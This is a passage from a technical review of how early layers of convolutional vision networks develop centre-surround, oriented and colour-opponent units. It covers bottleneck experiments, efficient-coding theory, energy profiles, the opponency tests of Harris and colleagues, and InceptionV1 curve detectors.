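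The oriented units in the third layer mostly took their input from centre-surround units arranged along the direction of their preferred edge, the same wiring Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cortex. When Lindsey and colleagues used two consecutive narrow layers to imitate the retina and its relay station, both layers became centre-surround and the oriented units moved to the next wide layer. They conclude that centre-surround units are advantageous as long as the signal has to pass through narrow layers, and that oriented units appear where the layers widen again.

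Narrowing a convolutional layer limits both how many numbers it passes on and how many different filters it has. To separate these effects, the team gave every position in the first two layers its own weights. Such a network has too many parameters to train from scratch, so they first trained the ordinary 32-channel version and then substituted the new layers. Centre-surround units still appeared, and a map of their responses to 10,000 images had two clusters, one on-centre and one off-centre. The limit on how many numbers the layer passes on therefore seems to matter more than the limit on how many different filters it has.

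The layer is narrow only compared with its neighbours. With one channel it passes on one number per pixel, as many as the greyscale image contains, and with four channels it passes on four times as many, so in principle it could copy the image. The filters may become round because very few of them have to cover every orientation, and a single oriented filter misses edges at right angles to it. This explanation works well for one channel but less well for four, since four filters could cover several orientations.

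A bottleneck can't be the only cause of centre-surround units, because in InceptionV1 they first appear in conv2d2, which has 192 channels, three times as many as the layer before it.

### How the team identified the types

Lindsey and colleagues identified the types mainly by eye, using gradient pictures like those of Harris and colleagues, again starting from a blank image. The second-layer pictures in this network hardly depended on the starting image. With different random starting images, their average standard deviation was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for the third layer and 0.036 for the fourth.

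They also used bars to measure how oriented each receptive field was. They found the bar that produced the strongest response, then presented bars of the same width at every angle and position. They divided the strongest response at the preferred angle by the strongest response at right angles to it, which gives 1 for a perfectly round field and more for an oriented one. The table gives the averages and 95% confidence intervals for networks with one channel in the second layer.

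| Receptive fields | Preferred angle ÷ right angle |
|---|---|
| Second layer (bottleneck) | 1.56 ± 0.22 |
| Third layer | 3.05 ± 0.30 |
| Fourth layer | 2.57 ± 0.27 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 ± 0.08 |

The bottleneck units are rounder than noise but not perfectly round. The test measures only orientation, so a plain blur with no inhibitory ring would also score 1. The evidence for the surround therefore comes from the pictures. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes a later version of the experiment that used colour images.

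The number of layers after the bottleneck affected what the units computed, even though their shapes looked much the same. With one channel and four later convolutional layers, a weighted sum of the pixels explained 90% of the variance in the bottleneck's responses. With fewer later layers, the responses became less linear and retained less of the image, but they made the ten classes easier to tell apart. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between passing on the image and starting to classify it. The same centre-surround shape therefore predicts a unit's behaviour better in some of these networks than in others.

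The linear part alone was useful for recognition. The team replaced the first two layers of a deep network with their best linear approximation, froze it and retrained the remaining layers. The classes were still much easier to separate in the next layer than in the first layer of a network without a bottleneck.

### A first layer with one filter

In *LGN-CNN*, Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) restricted the first layer to a single 7×7 filter. LGN stands for lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. The second layer has 64 filters of 11×11, and the rest of the network is conventional. They trained the network on 5,000 greyscale photographs from STL-10, each cropped to a circle and rotated by five random angles.

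The single filter developed a round centre and a ring. Its correlation with the Laplacian of a Gaussian was 95.21%, which leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained. The 11×11 filter in the group's later network had a similar correlation of 93.67%. With two filters, one became on-centre and the other off-centre, even though the many contours in the photographs might have favoured oriented filters.

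The correlation was still 93.77% without rotating the photographs, so rotation was not essential. To measure roundness separately, the team correlated the filter with its own average over 360 rotations. This correlation was 97.15% for the published filter, but as low as 85.40% with a different depth and a weaker penalty on large weights. The team published the roundest of the twelve filters they compared, so a typical one would look somewhat less regular.

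These correlations ignore any constant added to all the weights, so they can't establish on their own that the ring inhibits. The team also filtered an illusion in which a shadow falls across a checkerboard, then reconstructed the picture with an approximate inverse of the filter. Two squares that both had a brightness of −0.50 in the original came out at −0.60 and +0.23, and people also see the second as lighter. The Laplacian of a Gaussian shifted them in the same directions. A blurring filter should not do this, because its inverse should restore the original shading. The learned filter apparently discards much of the gradual variation in brightness, as a centre-surround filter should.

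Bertoni and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the roundness. If rotating a filter never changes the training error, and only one filter minimises that error, then that filter must look the same when rotated, so it must be round. However, a real network can have many minima, and the proof covers only a much simpler model with one filter and a rectification. When they trained that model, its filter came out close to a plain Gaussian, without a pronounced ring. Symmetry may therefore explain why a single filter is round, but it does not explain the inhibitory surround.

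The single filter also seemed to make the next layer more regular. In a separate comparison, Gabor formulas matched second-layer filters with a mean correlation of 93.50%, compared with 71.62% for the first layer of an ordinary network. But the team fitted the second-layer filters only after combining them with the single filter, which probably smooths the weights and makes a good fit easier.

### Efficient coding and the inhibitory surround

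The usual explanation for the ring comes from Barlow, who proposed, before these networks existed, that the early stages of vision reduce redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so a cell that signalled the brightness at one point would mostly repeat its neighbours' signals. An on-centre cell instead subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings and signals the difference. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) summarise the idea as decorrelating natural scenes, though they noted that nobody had yet directly tested how efficient the retina's code is.

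Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, turned the idea into a calculation that includes noise. An image can be described as a sum of stripe patterns, from coarse to fine. In natural scenes, the coarse patterns vary far more than the fine ones. To remove the correlations between neighbouring points, a filter has to weaken the coarse patterns and strengthen the fine ones until all of them vary equally, which is called whitening. But fine patterns are so faint that noise can be stronger than they are, and amplifying them would then mostly amplify the noise. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, therefore argue that the retina whitens its input only as far as the noise permits.

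The best filter then responds weakly to coarse patterns, strongly to intermediate ones and weakly to the finest. A difference of Gaussians has this profile because its narrow Gaussian averages away the finest detail, and subtracting the wide one removes most of the coarse variation.

The 1990 solution applies to encodings that are linear and "nondivergent", meaning roughly that they don't spread the signal over additional channels. It agreed with measurements from one class of retinal cells at every signal-to-noise ratio. A network with a single channel near the input is nondivergent by design, and the bottleneck with one channel and four later layers was nearly linear. It is therefore not so surprising that networks trained to recognise objects learned filters similar in shape to the one derived for transmitting images.

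Efficient coding can produce either centre-surround or oriented filters, depending on which resource is scarce. Lindsey and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Karklin and Simoncelli that produced centre-surround fields with noise and a penalty on firing, but edge detectors without the noise. They tried to reproduce the centre-surround result in their own network by adding noise to the images and penalising activity. Without a bottleneck, the units stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do its task.

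### The energy profile of a whole layer

Chowers and Weiss compare entire first layers, instead of sorting the filters one by one. They run PCA on small patches of the training images. The resulting components are close to stripe patterns of different fineness, and the layer's energy profile lists its average sensitivity to each of them:

$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k\cdot u_i\right)^2$$

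Here $w_k$ is one of the layer's $K$ filters and $u_i$ is the $i$-th component. For 3×3 filters on colour images, the profile has 27 entries. The similarity of two layers is the correlation between their profiles.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 with different starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
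| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Profiles from different datasets also resemble one another, with a peak at intermediate fineness. Since random labels produce nearly the same profile, Chowers and Weiss looked for a cause in the images and the training procedure. They analysed a much simpler network, which has no rectification and averages each filter's response over the image. If the labels are unrelated to the strength of the individual components, its profile after $t$ training steps is approximately

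$$e_i\propto\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly component $i$ varies in the images and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. An example with $\eta=0.005$ and three components shows how the peak arises:

| Training steps | Coarse (λ = 10) | Intermediate (λ = 1) | Fine (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
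| No limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

At first the filters pick up the coarse component, because it varies most. With unlimited training the sensitivities become proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, which is complete whitening. After 200 steps, only the sensitivity to the coarse component has reached that limit. The sensitivity to the intermediate component is nearly two thirds of the way there and the sensitivity to the fine one has hardly changed, so the profile peaks at the intermediate component.

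In Atick and Redlich's theory, noise limits the whitening of fine patterns. Here, the length of training limits it, and the training objective has no term for whitening.

The formula also fits real, nonlinear networks, with correlations from 0.90 on ImageNet to 0.96 on CelebA, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that gave the best fit. The first layers of real networks only partly whiten their input. Responses ten pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for the raw pixels.

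Two further experiments tested the explanation by changing the data. In one, the team amplified a single component in every patch, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicts. In the other, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by the strength of one component. The profile no longer matched the one for random labels, and for one component the correlation dropped to around zero. The usual consistency therefore depends on ordinary labels, such as "truck" or "frog", being almost uncorrelated with the strength of any single component.

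### Equal profiles with different shapes

An energy profile doesn't determine the shapes of the filters. Consider a layer with two bar detectors, $V$ for vertical lines and $H$ for horizontal ones:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\0&2&0\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$:

$$\frac{V+H}{\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&4&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \frac{V-H}{\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&-1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

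The first new filter is on-centre, and the second has a saddle shape with no centre. If the bar detectors give responses $a$ and $b$ to some patch, the new filters give $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, and

$$\frac{(a+b)^2}{2}+\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}=a^2+b^2$$

The total is the same for every patch, including each of the components $u_i$, so the two layers have identical energy profiles even though one contains only oriented filters and the other contains a centre-surround filter. The same holds for any orthogonal mixing (rotation or reflection) of the whole set of filters. Chowers and Weiss regard this as an advantage, because the measure ignores differences that a later layer could undo by mixing the channels. But it is a serious limitation for classifying filters, because two training runs whose energy profiles have a correlation of 0.99 can have completely different proportions of edge detectors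 and centre-surround filters.

The derivation of the formula makes the point even more strongly. In the simplified network, every filter receives the same update at every step, so

$$w_k(t)=\bar w(t)+w_k(0)$$

where $\bar w(t)$ is the average filter after $t$ steps and $w_k(0)$ is the filter's random starting value. All the filters learn one shared shape. The model therefore predicts the energy profiles of real layers well although it has no types of filter to distinguish.

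The efficient-coding argument leaves the same freedom. Whitening determines how sensitive a layer should be to each spatial frequency, but both round and oriented filters can provide that sensitivity. Whitening leads to centre-surround filters only with an additional restriction, such as limiting the layer to one filter.

### Colour filters or edge filters

Changing the input can replace one dominant type with another. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without the labels. Their method, DeepCluster, alternates between grouping the images with k-means according to the network's current features and training the network to predict each image's group.

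Caron and colleagues found that most first-layer filters captured only colour when the network was trained on raw colour images. After they preprocessed the images with Sobel filters, which measure how brightness changes horizontally and vertically, the first layer consisted of edge detectors. They judged this from pictures of the filters and gave no counts, but the difference is clear.

Part of this follows directly from the preprocessing, which removes colour before the network receives the image, so colour filters could not develop. Sobel filters are also edge detectors themselves, so a first-layer filter that only copied one of their outputs would already respond to edges in the original photograph.

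When AlexNet was trained on raw images with DeepCluster's target, colour filters dominated. The original AlexNet, trained with labels on the same collection, developed both striped filters and colour blobs. The target may not be the only reason for the difference, because Caron and colleagues also changed how AlexNet normalises its activity. Still, the result suggests that the consistency Chowers and Weiss report may not extend to other training targets. Their networks all learned to predict labels, real or random, and a layer made up mainly of plain colour filters would probably have a different energy profile.

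### Matching units across training runs

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues tested whether individual units recur when the same network is retrained from new random weights. They ran images through separately trained networks and paired units by the correlation between their responses. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some filters evidently recur almost exactly, while others are rare and do not always develop. Of the five convolutional layers, the first matched best on average and the fourth worst.

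The result depends partly on how units are paired. If pairing is one-to-one, a good match for a unit may already be taken. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) reports that one-to-one pairing left between 25% and 50% of the units in ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-100 without their most correlated counterpart. A low score can therefore mean that one unit in the first network corresponds to several in the second.

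Newer work supports moderate agreement between networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that large comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues in 2025 and by Khosla and Williams in 2023 found that vision networks match unit by unit clearly better than chance, with early layers tending to match early layers. Language models seem to match much less. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes a test of five separately trained copies of GPT-2 in which only 1–5% of neurons met the criterion for universality. The criteria differ between these studies, so this result is at most a reason not to assume that units generally recur.

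Some agreement between networks arises without training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores how well the main dimensions of one network's responses reappear in others. These dimensions combine many units, so they are not early filters. Against 162 trained models, random noise scored 0.030 and untrained networks scored 0.047, but the untrained networks scored 0.223 when compared with one another. Networks can therefore resemble one another simply because they process the same images in similar ways, so a study of matching filters should include untrained networks as a baseline.

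Matching units is also different from matching types. Two vertical Gabor filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle belong to the same family, but their weighted sums have almost no correlation across a large set of photographs. If one training run produced the first filter and another run produced the second, a search for matching units would list both as specific to their networks. A first-layer filter whose best match has a correlation of 0.3 may therefore be a rare type or an uncommon version of a familiar one.

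## Testing units with gratings, colours and drawn shapes

Physiologists classify a cell by presenting stimuli and recording its responses. Researchers can do the same with an artificial unit, whose response to any image they can read exactly. The opponency test of Harris and colleagues works this way. Once someone has chosen the stimuli, the test requires no human judgement, so researchers can use it to check labels that people have assigned by looking at pictures.

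### The procedure

Each unit receives two sets of images. The first contains gratings that run from black to white, in many combinations of angle, stripe width and phase. The second contains 360 uniform patches of colour, one for each degree of hue, at full saturation and a lightness of 0.5. The baseline is the unit's response to a black image, in which every input is zero.

The program compares the responses to each set with the baseline. A unit is opponent if its responses fall both above and below the baseline, non-opponent if they depart from it in only one direction, and unresponsive if they never depart from it. The program allows no margin, so a response a millionth below the baseline counts as inhibition. Harris and colleagues reject a fixed margin because every unit has its own scale, so the same margin could be strict for one unit and lenient for another.

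Edge detectors and centre-surround units both count as spatially opponent, so only their orientation tuning can separate them. A centre-surround unit should respond strongly to stripes of certain widths and phases at almost any angle. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, an earlier version of the work, describes measuring orientation tuning by averaging a unit's responses over all phases at each angle, using the stripe width that produces the strongest response.

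The averaging can hide the tuning of a unit that behaves linearly. Suppose a unit's response swings between 1 and 7 as vertical stripes drift across it and stays at 4 for horizontal stripes. Its average is 4 at both angles, even though the unit is clearly oriented. Taking the strongest response at each angle, as Lindsey and colleagues did with bars, would reveal the difference. For individual units, Harris and colleagues later plotted the response against angle at a single phase, which also avoids the problem.

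### Four units from one bottleneck

Harris and colleagues demonstrate the test on a network with four channels in its second layer and two more convolutional layers before the fully connected ones. They compare the results with gradient pictures of the four units.

| Unit | Appearance in the gradient picture | Gratings | Hues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey edge filter, or possibly a dark centre with a magenta surround | Opponent | Opponent |
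| 2 | Centre-surround, in red and blue or magenta and cyan | Non-opponent | Non-opponent |
| 3 | Grey edge filter | Opponent | Opponent |
| 4 | Grey edge filter | Opponent | Opponent |

The only unit that clearly looks centre-surround is therefore the only one that fails both tests. It responds most strongly to pure blue (a hue of 240°) and to gratings at angles between 0° and 45°, although a round receptive field should respond equally to all angles. This dependence on angle is better evidence against the centre-surround label than the lack of inhibition, which might be due to the choice of baseline.

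The example also shows that a count of opponent units can include units that aren't centre-surround. In the original greyscale experiments, second layers with four channels became centre-surround. Here three of the four units look like edge filters, but the test puts them in the same class as centre-surround units. Harris and colleagues report the shares of opponent, non-opponent and unresponsive units across their networks, but they don't report how many of the opponent units are round and how many are oriented.

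### Which linear units pass

For a unit that only computes a weighted sum of pixels, one can work out exactly what the grating test requires. A grating that runs from black to white is a uniform grey of 0.5 plus a wave of amplitude 0.5. Let $G(0)$ be the sum of the unit's weights, which is its gain for uniform light, and let $|G(f)|$ be its gain for stripes of frequency $f$. As the stripes drift, the difference between the response and the baseline ranges from

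$$\tfrac12\big(G(0)-|G(f)|\big)\quad\text{to}\quad\tfrac12\big(G(0)+|G(f)|\big)$$

These two limits have opposite signs only if $|G(f)|$ is greater than $|G(0)|$. A linear unit is therefore spatially opponent if and only if its gain at some tested frequency exceeds its gain for uniform light.

Two one-dimensional kernels illustrate the rule. The kernel −0.2, 1, −0.2 has a gain of $1-0.4\cos(2\pi f)$, where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel and is at most 0.5, when the stripes are one pixel wide. The kernel 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 is a blur with a gain of $0.5+0.5\cos(2\pi f)$, which never exceeds 1.

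| Kernel | Gain for uniform light | Gain for the finest stripes | Response with the middle on a bright stripe | Response with the middle on a dark stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 1, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no bias the baseline is 0, so the kernel with inhibitory flanks is opponent and the blur is not. The grating test is more reliable for this distinction than sorting by shape. The clustering method could not separate the two kernels, because subtracting the mean from a blur gives it a false surround.

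A weak surround can still escape it. For a difference of Gaussians, let $A_c$ and $A_s$ be the total weights of the centre and the surround, with $A_s$ no larger than $A_c$. The gain exceeds its value for uniform light at some frequency only if

$$\frac{A_s}{A_c}>\frac{r_c^2}{r_s^2}$$

To pass the test, a surround twice as wide as the centre needs more than a quarter of the centre's total weight. With less weight, the surround still inhibits the unit, and a ring of light that missed the centre would push the response below the baseline, but no grating can. The colour centre-surround units of InceptionV1 are generally more sensitive to the centre than to the surround, so some might fail the test for this reason.

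For uniform patches of colour, only the total weight on each channel matters. The 360 patches include pure red, pure green and pure blue, so a linear unit is colour opponent exactly when at least one of its three totals is positive and at least one is negative.

Under these rules, the program would classify a perfectly balanced red-on-cyan unit, a textbook colour centre-surround unit, as unresponsive to both the grey gratings and the uniform colours. Such a unit might have centre weights of +1 for red and −½ each for green and blue, and ring totals of −1, +½ and +½. Grey light contains equal amounts of the three colours, so the weights cancel within the centre and within the ring, and the unit does not respond to any grey grating. It does not respond to a uniform colour either, because the ring cancels the centre. A red spot on a cyan ground produces a response of 2, and a cyan spot on red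 produces −2, but neither test includes such an image. Gratings that alternated between red and cyan would detect the unit.

Real units are unlikely to balance so exactly. But if a unit comes close, the small remaining imbalance could determine its class, since there is no margin for error.

### The resting level

Rectification also means that a unit whose output for a black image is zero cannot be opponent, whatever its weights, as with the +8 kernel earlier. In the first layer, only a positive bias can raise this baseline above zero.

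Harris and colleagues use each unit's values before rectification to find the hue that inhibits it most, but they classify the units by their rectified outputs. Applying the same classification rule to the values before rectification would show how many units are classed as non-opponent only because their resting output is zero.

The resting level may depend on the width of the layer. In a wide layer, one unit can signal increases in a quantity and another can signal decreases, and both can rest at zero. In a layer with one channel, the only unit needs a positive resting level to signal changes in both directions. Narrowing a layer could therefore raise the share of opponent units without changing the shape of any receptive field. The findings of Lindsey and colleagues fit this explanation, because the one-channel bottleneck in their deepest networks was nearly linear, and a nearly linear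 unit cannot output zero for many of its inputs.

The lack of a margin also makes the results depend on the number of stimuli. An additional grating can turn a non-opponent unit into an opponent one, but never the reverse, so a larger set of gratings can only raise the share. A relative measure would avoid the difficulty of different scales:

$$\frac{\text{baseline}-\text{lowest response}}{\text{highest response}-\text{lowest response}}$$

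This ratio is zero or negative for a unit whose responses never fall below the baseline. It is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, for the linear version of the kernel −0.2, 1, −0.2 with the finest stripes. A unit that barely dipped below its baseline would score close to zero, so readers could see how many units were put in their class because of such a small dip.

### Results by bottleneck width

Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings. The main setting is a colour version of the network that Lindsey and colleagues used, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels in the second layer and between zero and four convolutional layers after it. They trained each design ten times, which gives 300 networks. Seven of the other settings also have 300 networks each. The ninth, ImageNet, has 90 because the team could train each design only three times.

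The table shows the pattern for colour CIFAR-10 in networks with several later layers. Harris and colleagues plot these results as curves, so few exact percentages are available.

| Layer | Narrow second layer | Wide second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Nearly all units are spatially opponent, and the colour-opponent share approaches 100% with one channel | Similar to the other layers |
| Third | Most units are non-opponent | Similar to the other layers |
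| Fourth | Opponent units return | Similar to the other layers |

Up to half the units were non-opponent for hue, except in the narrowest networks. Almost every unit responded to at least one grating. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent, and so were classed as double opponent. This overlap comes partly from the tests themselves, because they share a baseline and a unit whose baseline is zero fails both.

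Harris and colleagues suggest that the third layer passes on the opponent code from the bottleneck, using filters that are tuned but not themselves opponent. Another possible explanation is the units' resting level, since the third layer has 32 channels and therefore has room for pairs of units that rest at zero.

Depth, as well as width, affects how many units are opponent. The last convolutional layer consistently had fewer opponent units and the one before it had more. Adding a layer moved this pattern one layer later. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* concludes that a layer's distance from the output matters more than its distance from the input. Knowing that the second layer is narrow is therefore not enough to predict the result, since that layer can be the last, the next to last or an early one, depending on the network's depth.

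### Preferred and inhibitory hues

Harris and colleagues also recorded the hues that excited and inhibited each unit most. In untrained networks, these clustered at red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, the hues at which every channel is either fully on or fully off. The same would happen with any linear unit, because only one channel changes between two neighbouring hues in this list, and it changes at a constant rate. A weighted sum of the channels therefore reaches its highest and lowest values at those two hues.

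Training made green and magenta more common and the other four hues less common. In networks with a narrow second layer, most colour-opponent units still had their extremes at the six special hues. In wider layers, many units responded most to an orange-red or to a blue between cyan and pure blue. A weighted sum of the channels cannot peak at these hues, so these units must be nonlinear. A separate measurement of how steeply the whole layer's response changes with hue supports this, because it was complicated in wide, shallow networks and close to a straight line in narrow, deep ones.

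However, a preferred hue isn't necessarily evidence of colour processing. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* describes the patches as equally luminous because they have the same lightness in the HSL colour system. But pure yellow has two channels fully on and pure blue has one. A unit that measured only brightness, by adding up red, green and blue, would respond twice as strongly to yellow as to blue and so look tuned to yellow. It would still be correctly classified as non-opponent for hue, because its response to a hue never falls below its response to black.

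### Controls with random weights

Harris and colleagues tested networks with random starting weights to find out whether training produces the opponent units. They found no spatially opponent or colour-opponent units, and concluded that all the opponency in their networks is learned.

The absence of even one opponent unit suggests another explanation. If the biases start at zero, as they often do, a black image produces zero in every layer. Rectified outputs cannot fall below zero, so no untrained unit could pass the test, however strongly its weights opposed one another. The result would then show that training changes the biases, but would provide little evidence about the receptive fields.

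A second, more informative control used networks with random weights whose mean and variance matched those of a trained network in each layer. Some of their units were opponent, so simple statistics of the weights explain part of the effect. But many of their units were unresponsive, which is rare in trained networks, and they did not show the same division between the second and third layers. The division between layers is therefore better evidence of learning than the presence of opponent units.

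### Controls with other images

The other settings keep the architecture but change the training images.

| Training images | Opponent units in the second layer | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | Spatially opponent units much as with colour images | The later layers also resemble those of the colour networks |
| CIFAR-10 in the CIELAB colour system | Nearly the same as with RGB | Green and blue are the commonest extremes |
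| House numbers (SVHN) | Spatially opponent units are abundant and increase as the layer narrows; colour-opponent ones increase only slightly | About 20% of units in the next two layers are spatially opponent at any width |
| ImageNet at 128×128 pixels | More in narrow layers, but the effect fades quickly as the layer widens | Accuracy is only 5 to 20% |
| Photographs of six kinds of scene | Many more than with ImageNet, in a pattern similar to CIFAR-10 | The next two layers resemble each other, except with one channel |
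| CIFAR-10 mosaics | Moderately fewer, for both space and colour | Later layers change less |
| CIFAR-10 with shuffled colour channels | Spatially opponent units remain; most colour-opponent ones disappear | Accuracy is generally lower, sometimes below that of greyscale networks |

Shuffling the colour channels gives the clearest result. Each image keeps its shapes, but red, green and blue change places at random, so a network cannot rely on grass being green. The loss of colour-opponent units shows that they depend on consistent links between colours and classes. The house-number results support this, since a digit's colour is unrelated to which digit it is.

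In the ninth setting, the team rotated every hue by 90° before training. The extra peak at orange-red moved by exactly 90° to green, so that peak must come from the colours in the photographs. The main peaks moved to whichever of the six special hues was closest to a 90° rotation. They could not move by exactly 90°, because the special hues are 60° apart and a linear unit can only have its strongest and weakest responses at those hues. The training images determine which of the six hues a linear unit responds to most strongly, and the RGB coding restricts its peak to those six.

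The mosaics are harder to interpret. Harris and colleagues cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, hoping to remove spatial opponency. But the squares keep any edges inside them, and the cuts create new ones. They suggest the effect depends heavily on the size of a unit's receptive field, which in the second layer covers 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 image. It is also unclear why colour-opponent units decline as much as spatially opponent ones, although a change in resting levels would affect both.

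The networks never learned ImageNet well enough to show how a competent network behaves. The scene photographs partly make up for this, because they have the same resolution and the largest networks classified up to 80% of them correctly. But with these photographs, the division between the second and later layers appeared only when the bottleneck had one channel. The rise in opponent units with a narrow second layer therefore holds fairly generally, but the alternation from layer to layer seems to be specific to CIFAR-10 and a few similar cases.

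### A ResNet-50 with a bottleneck

In *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) added a bottleneck to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, to test a network that can handle ImageNet. They found some of the same properties as in the small networks but notable differences in colour opponency. Harris (2022) explains in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* that the images pass through a layer of 32 channels and then a layer of 1 to 32 channels before they reach the ResNet. All 18 trained networks came within two percentage points of the standard network's 76.15% accuracy.

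When the bottleneck had one channel, neither it nor the next layer had any colour-opponent units. In the small CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, nearly all the bottleneck units were colour opponent at this width. Gradient pictures of the single-channel units showed small centre-surround fields. However, some units in 32-channel bottlenecks also looked centre-surround, and Harris considers it unclear whether they match the type that Lindsey and colleagues described.

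He suspected that the single channel carried brightness, and tested this with uniform grey patches from black to white, changing the baseline from black to a mid-grey of 0.5. Most of the colour-opponent units were also "luminance opponent". Layers with fewer than four channels had more units that were luminance opponent but not colour opponent.

The word "opponent" has a different meaning here. With a mid-grey baseline, a linear unit's response to a patch of brightness $x$ differs from its baseline response by $G(0)(x-0.5)$, which changes sign at 0.5 unless the unit's weights add up to zero. A plain blur therefore passes the test, while a perfectly balanced centre-surround unit does not respond. Harris acknowledges that any unit whose extremes of response occur at the extremes of brightness will pass, and he treats the result mainly as a sign of linearity.

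Changing the baseline would alter the grating test just as much. A grating's average brightness is 0.5, so a linear unit's response to it swings equally far above and below its response to mid-grey. If the mid-grey response were the baseline, every linear unit that responds to any grating would count as spatially opponent, including the blur 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Physiologists usually measure a cell's inhibition against its resting activity. An artificial unit has no natural resting state, so the experimenter has to choose a baseline, and that choice can change the share of opponent units from none to all.

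A black baseline can also be ambiguous. Harris trained these networks on normalised images, in which zero stands for the average colour of the collection. An all-zero test image therefore represents black if it is normalised in the same way, and the average colour if it is not.

The networks still used colour when they had no colour-opponent units. Harris generated images that a single-channel network would confidently classify as fruits, and they had the right colours, such as red for strawberries and yellow for lemons. A single channel can separate some hues by responding to them at different levels, even if none of the responses falls below the baseline. The additional opponent units also had no obvious practical benefit. Networks with narrow bottlenecks were slightly less accurate when Harris altered the images to cause mistakes.

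### Colour selectivity without inhibition

Other measures of selectivity use real image patches instead of designed stimuli. Harris and colleagues describe one by Rafegas and Vanrell (2018), who collected the patches that excited each unit most. The index is high when these patches have similar colours. Rafegas and Vanrell called a unit double opponent if it was selective for two colours with roughly opposite hues. The usual pairs were red and cyan, blue and yellow, and magenta and green.

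Harris and colleagues object that the index ignores inhibition, so it cannot distinguish an opponent unit from one that both colours excite. For example, a unit might compute the absolute difference between the red channel and the average of the other two. Pure red and pure cyan would both give 1, grey would give 0, and no colour would give a response below that to black. The unit's best patches would contain two opposite colours, but it is not opponent. Conversely, if red excites a unit and cyan inhibits it, all its best patches may be red, and the index would treat this opponent unit as one with a single preferred colour.

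However, the index could find a unit that both tests of Harris and colleagues, uniform hues and grey gratings, miss. Photographs contain spots of one colour on a ground of another, and the best patches for the balanced red-on-cyan unit would show a red spot on cyan. But collecting the best patches for every unit takes much more computation, and the result depends on the photographs available. The two approaches are better used together.

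### Several tests of one family

The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's units by hand tested one family, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, far more thoroughly than the rest. They expected this to take a week, but it took months. They split the label "curve detector" into four claims: that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something else that tends to appear with them; that the units respond to many kinds of curves; that they have no second function; and that together they cover every orientation.

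The researchers first tested unit 379 with ordinary photographs. Its weighted sum before rectification averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. The crops came in equal numbers from each level of response. Almost all the strong responses were to curves near the preferred orientation, and the lowest values were for curves turned more than 45° away from it. Some curves therefore excite the unit and others inhibit it. Under the rule of Harris and colleagues, it would still count as non-opponent if its output for a black image were zero.

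Weak responses were much more common than strong ones, and many of the crops that caused them contained no curve that the labeller could see. To judge how much this matters, the team weighted each level of response by how often it occurs:

$$a\,p(a)$$

where $a$ is the response and $p(a)$ its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The team attributes the remainder to labelling errors and noise. The labeller had begun to see afterimages of curves and found faint ones hard to judge, and later visualisations revealed subtle curves that he had missed. That may be right, but the 45% is too large to dismiss on the evidence of a single labeller who was also an author of the study.

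To control the stimuli more closely, the team drew curves of every orientation and a range of radii. Some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Each unit responded most strongly to curves of one orientation, across a wide range of radii. Adding colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of angles.

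This raised the possibility that the units detect any outline that runs in the right direction. To test this, the researchers drew angles and rounded them off in stages until they became arcs. The strongest response increased at every stage. Comparing a preferred shape with the shapes most similar to it is much more informative than showing that the units respond to the preferred shape.

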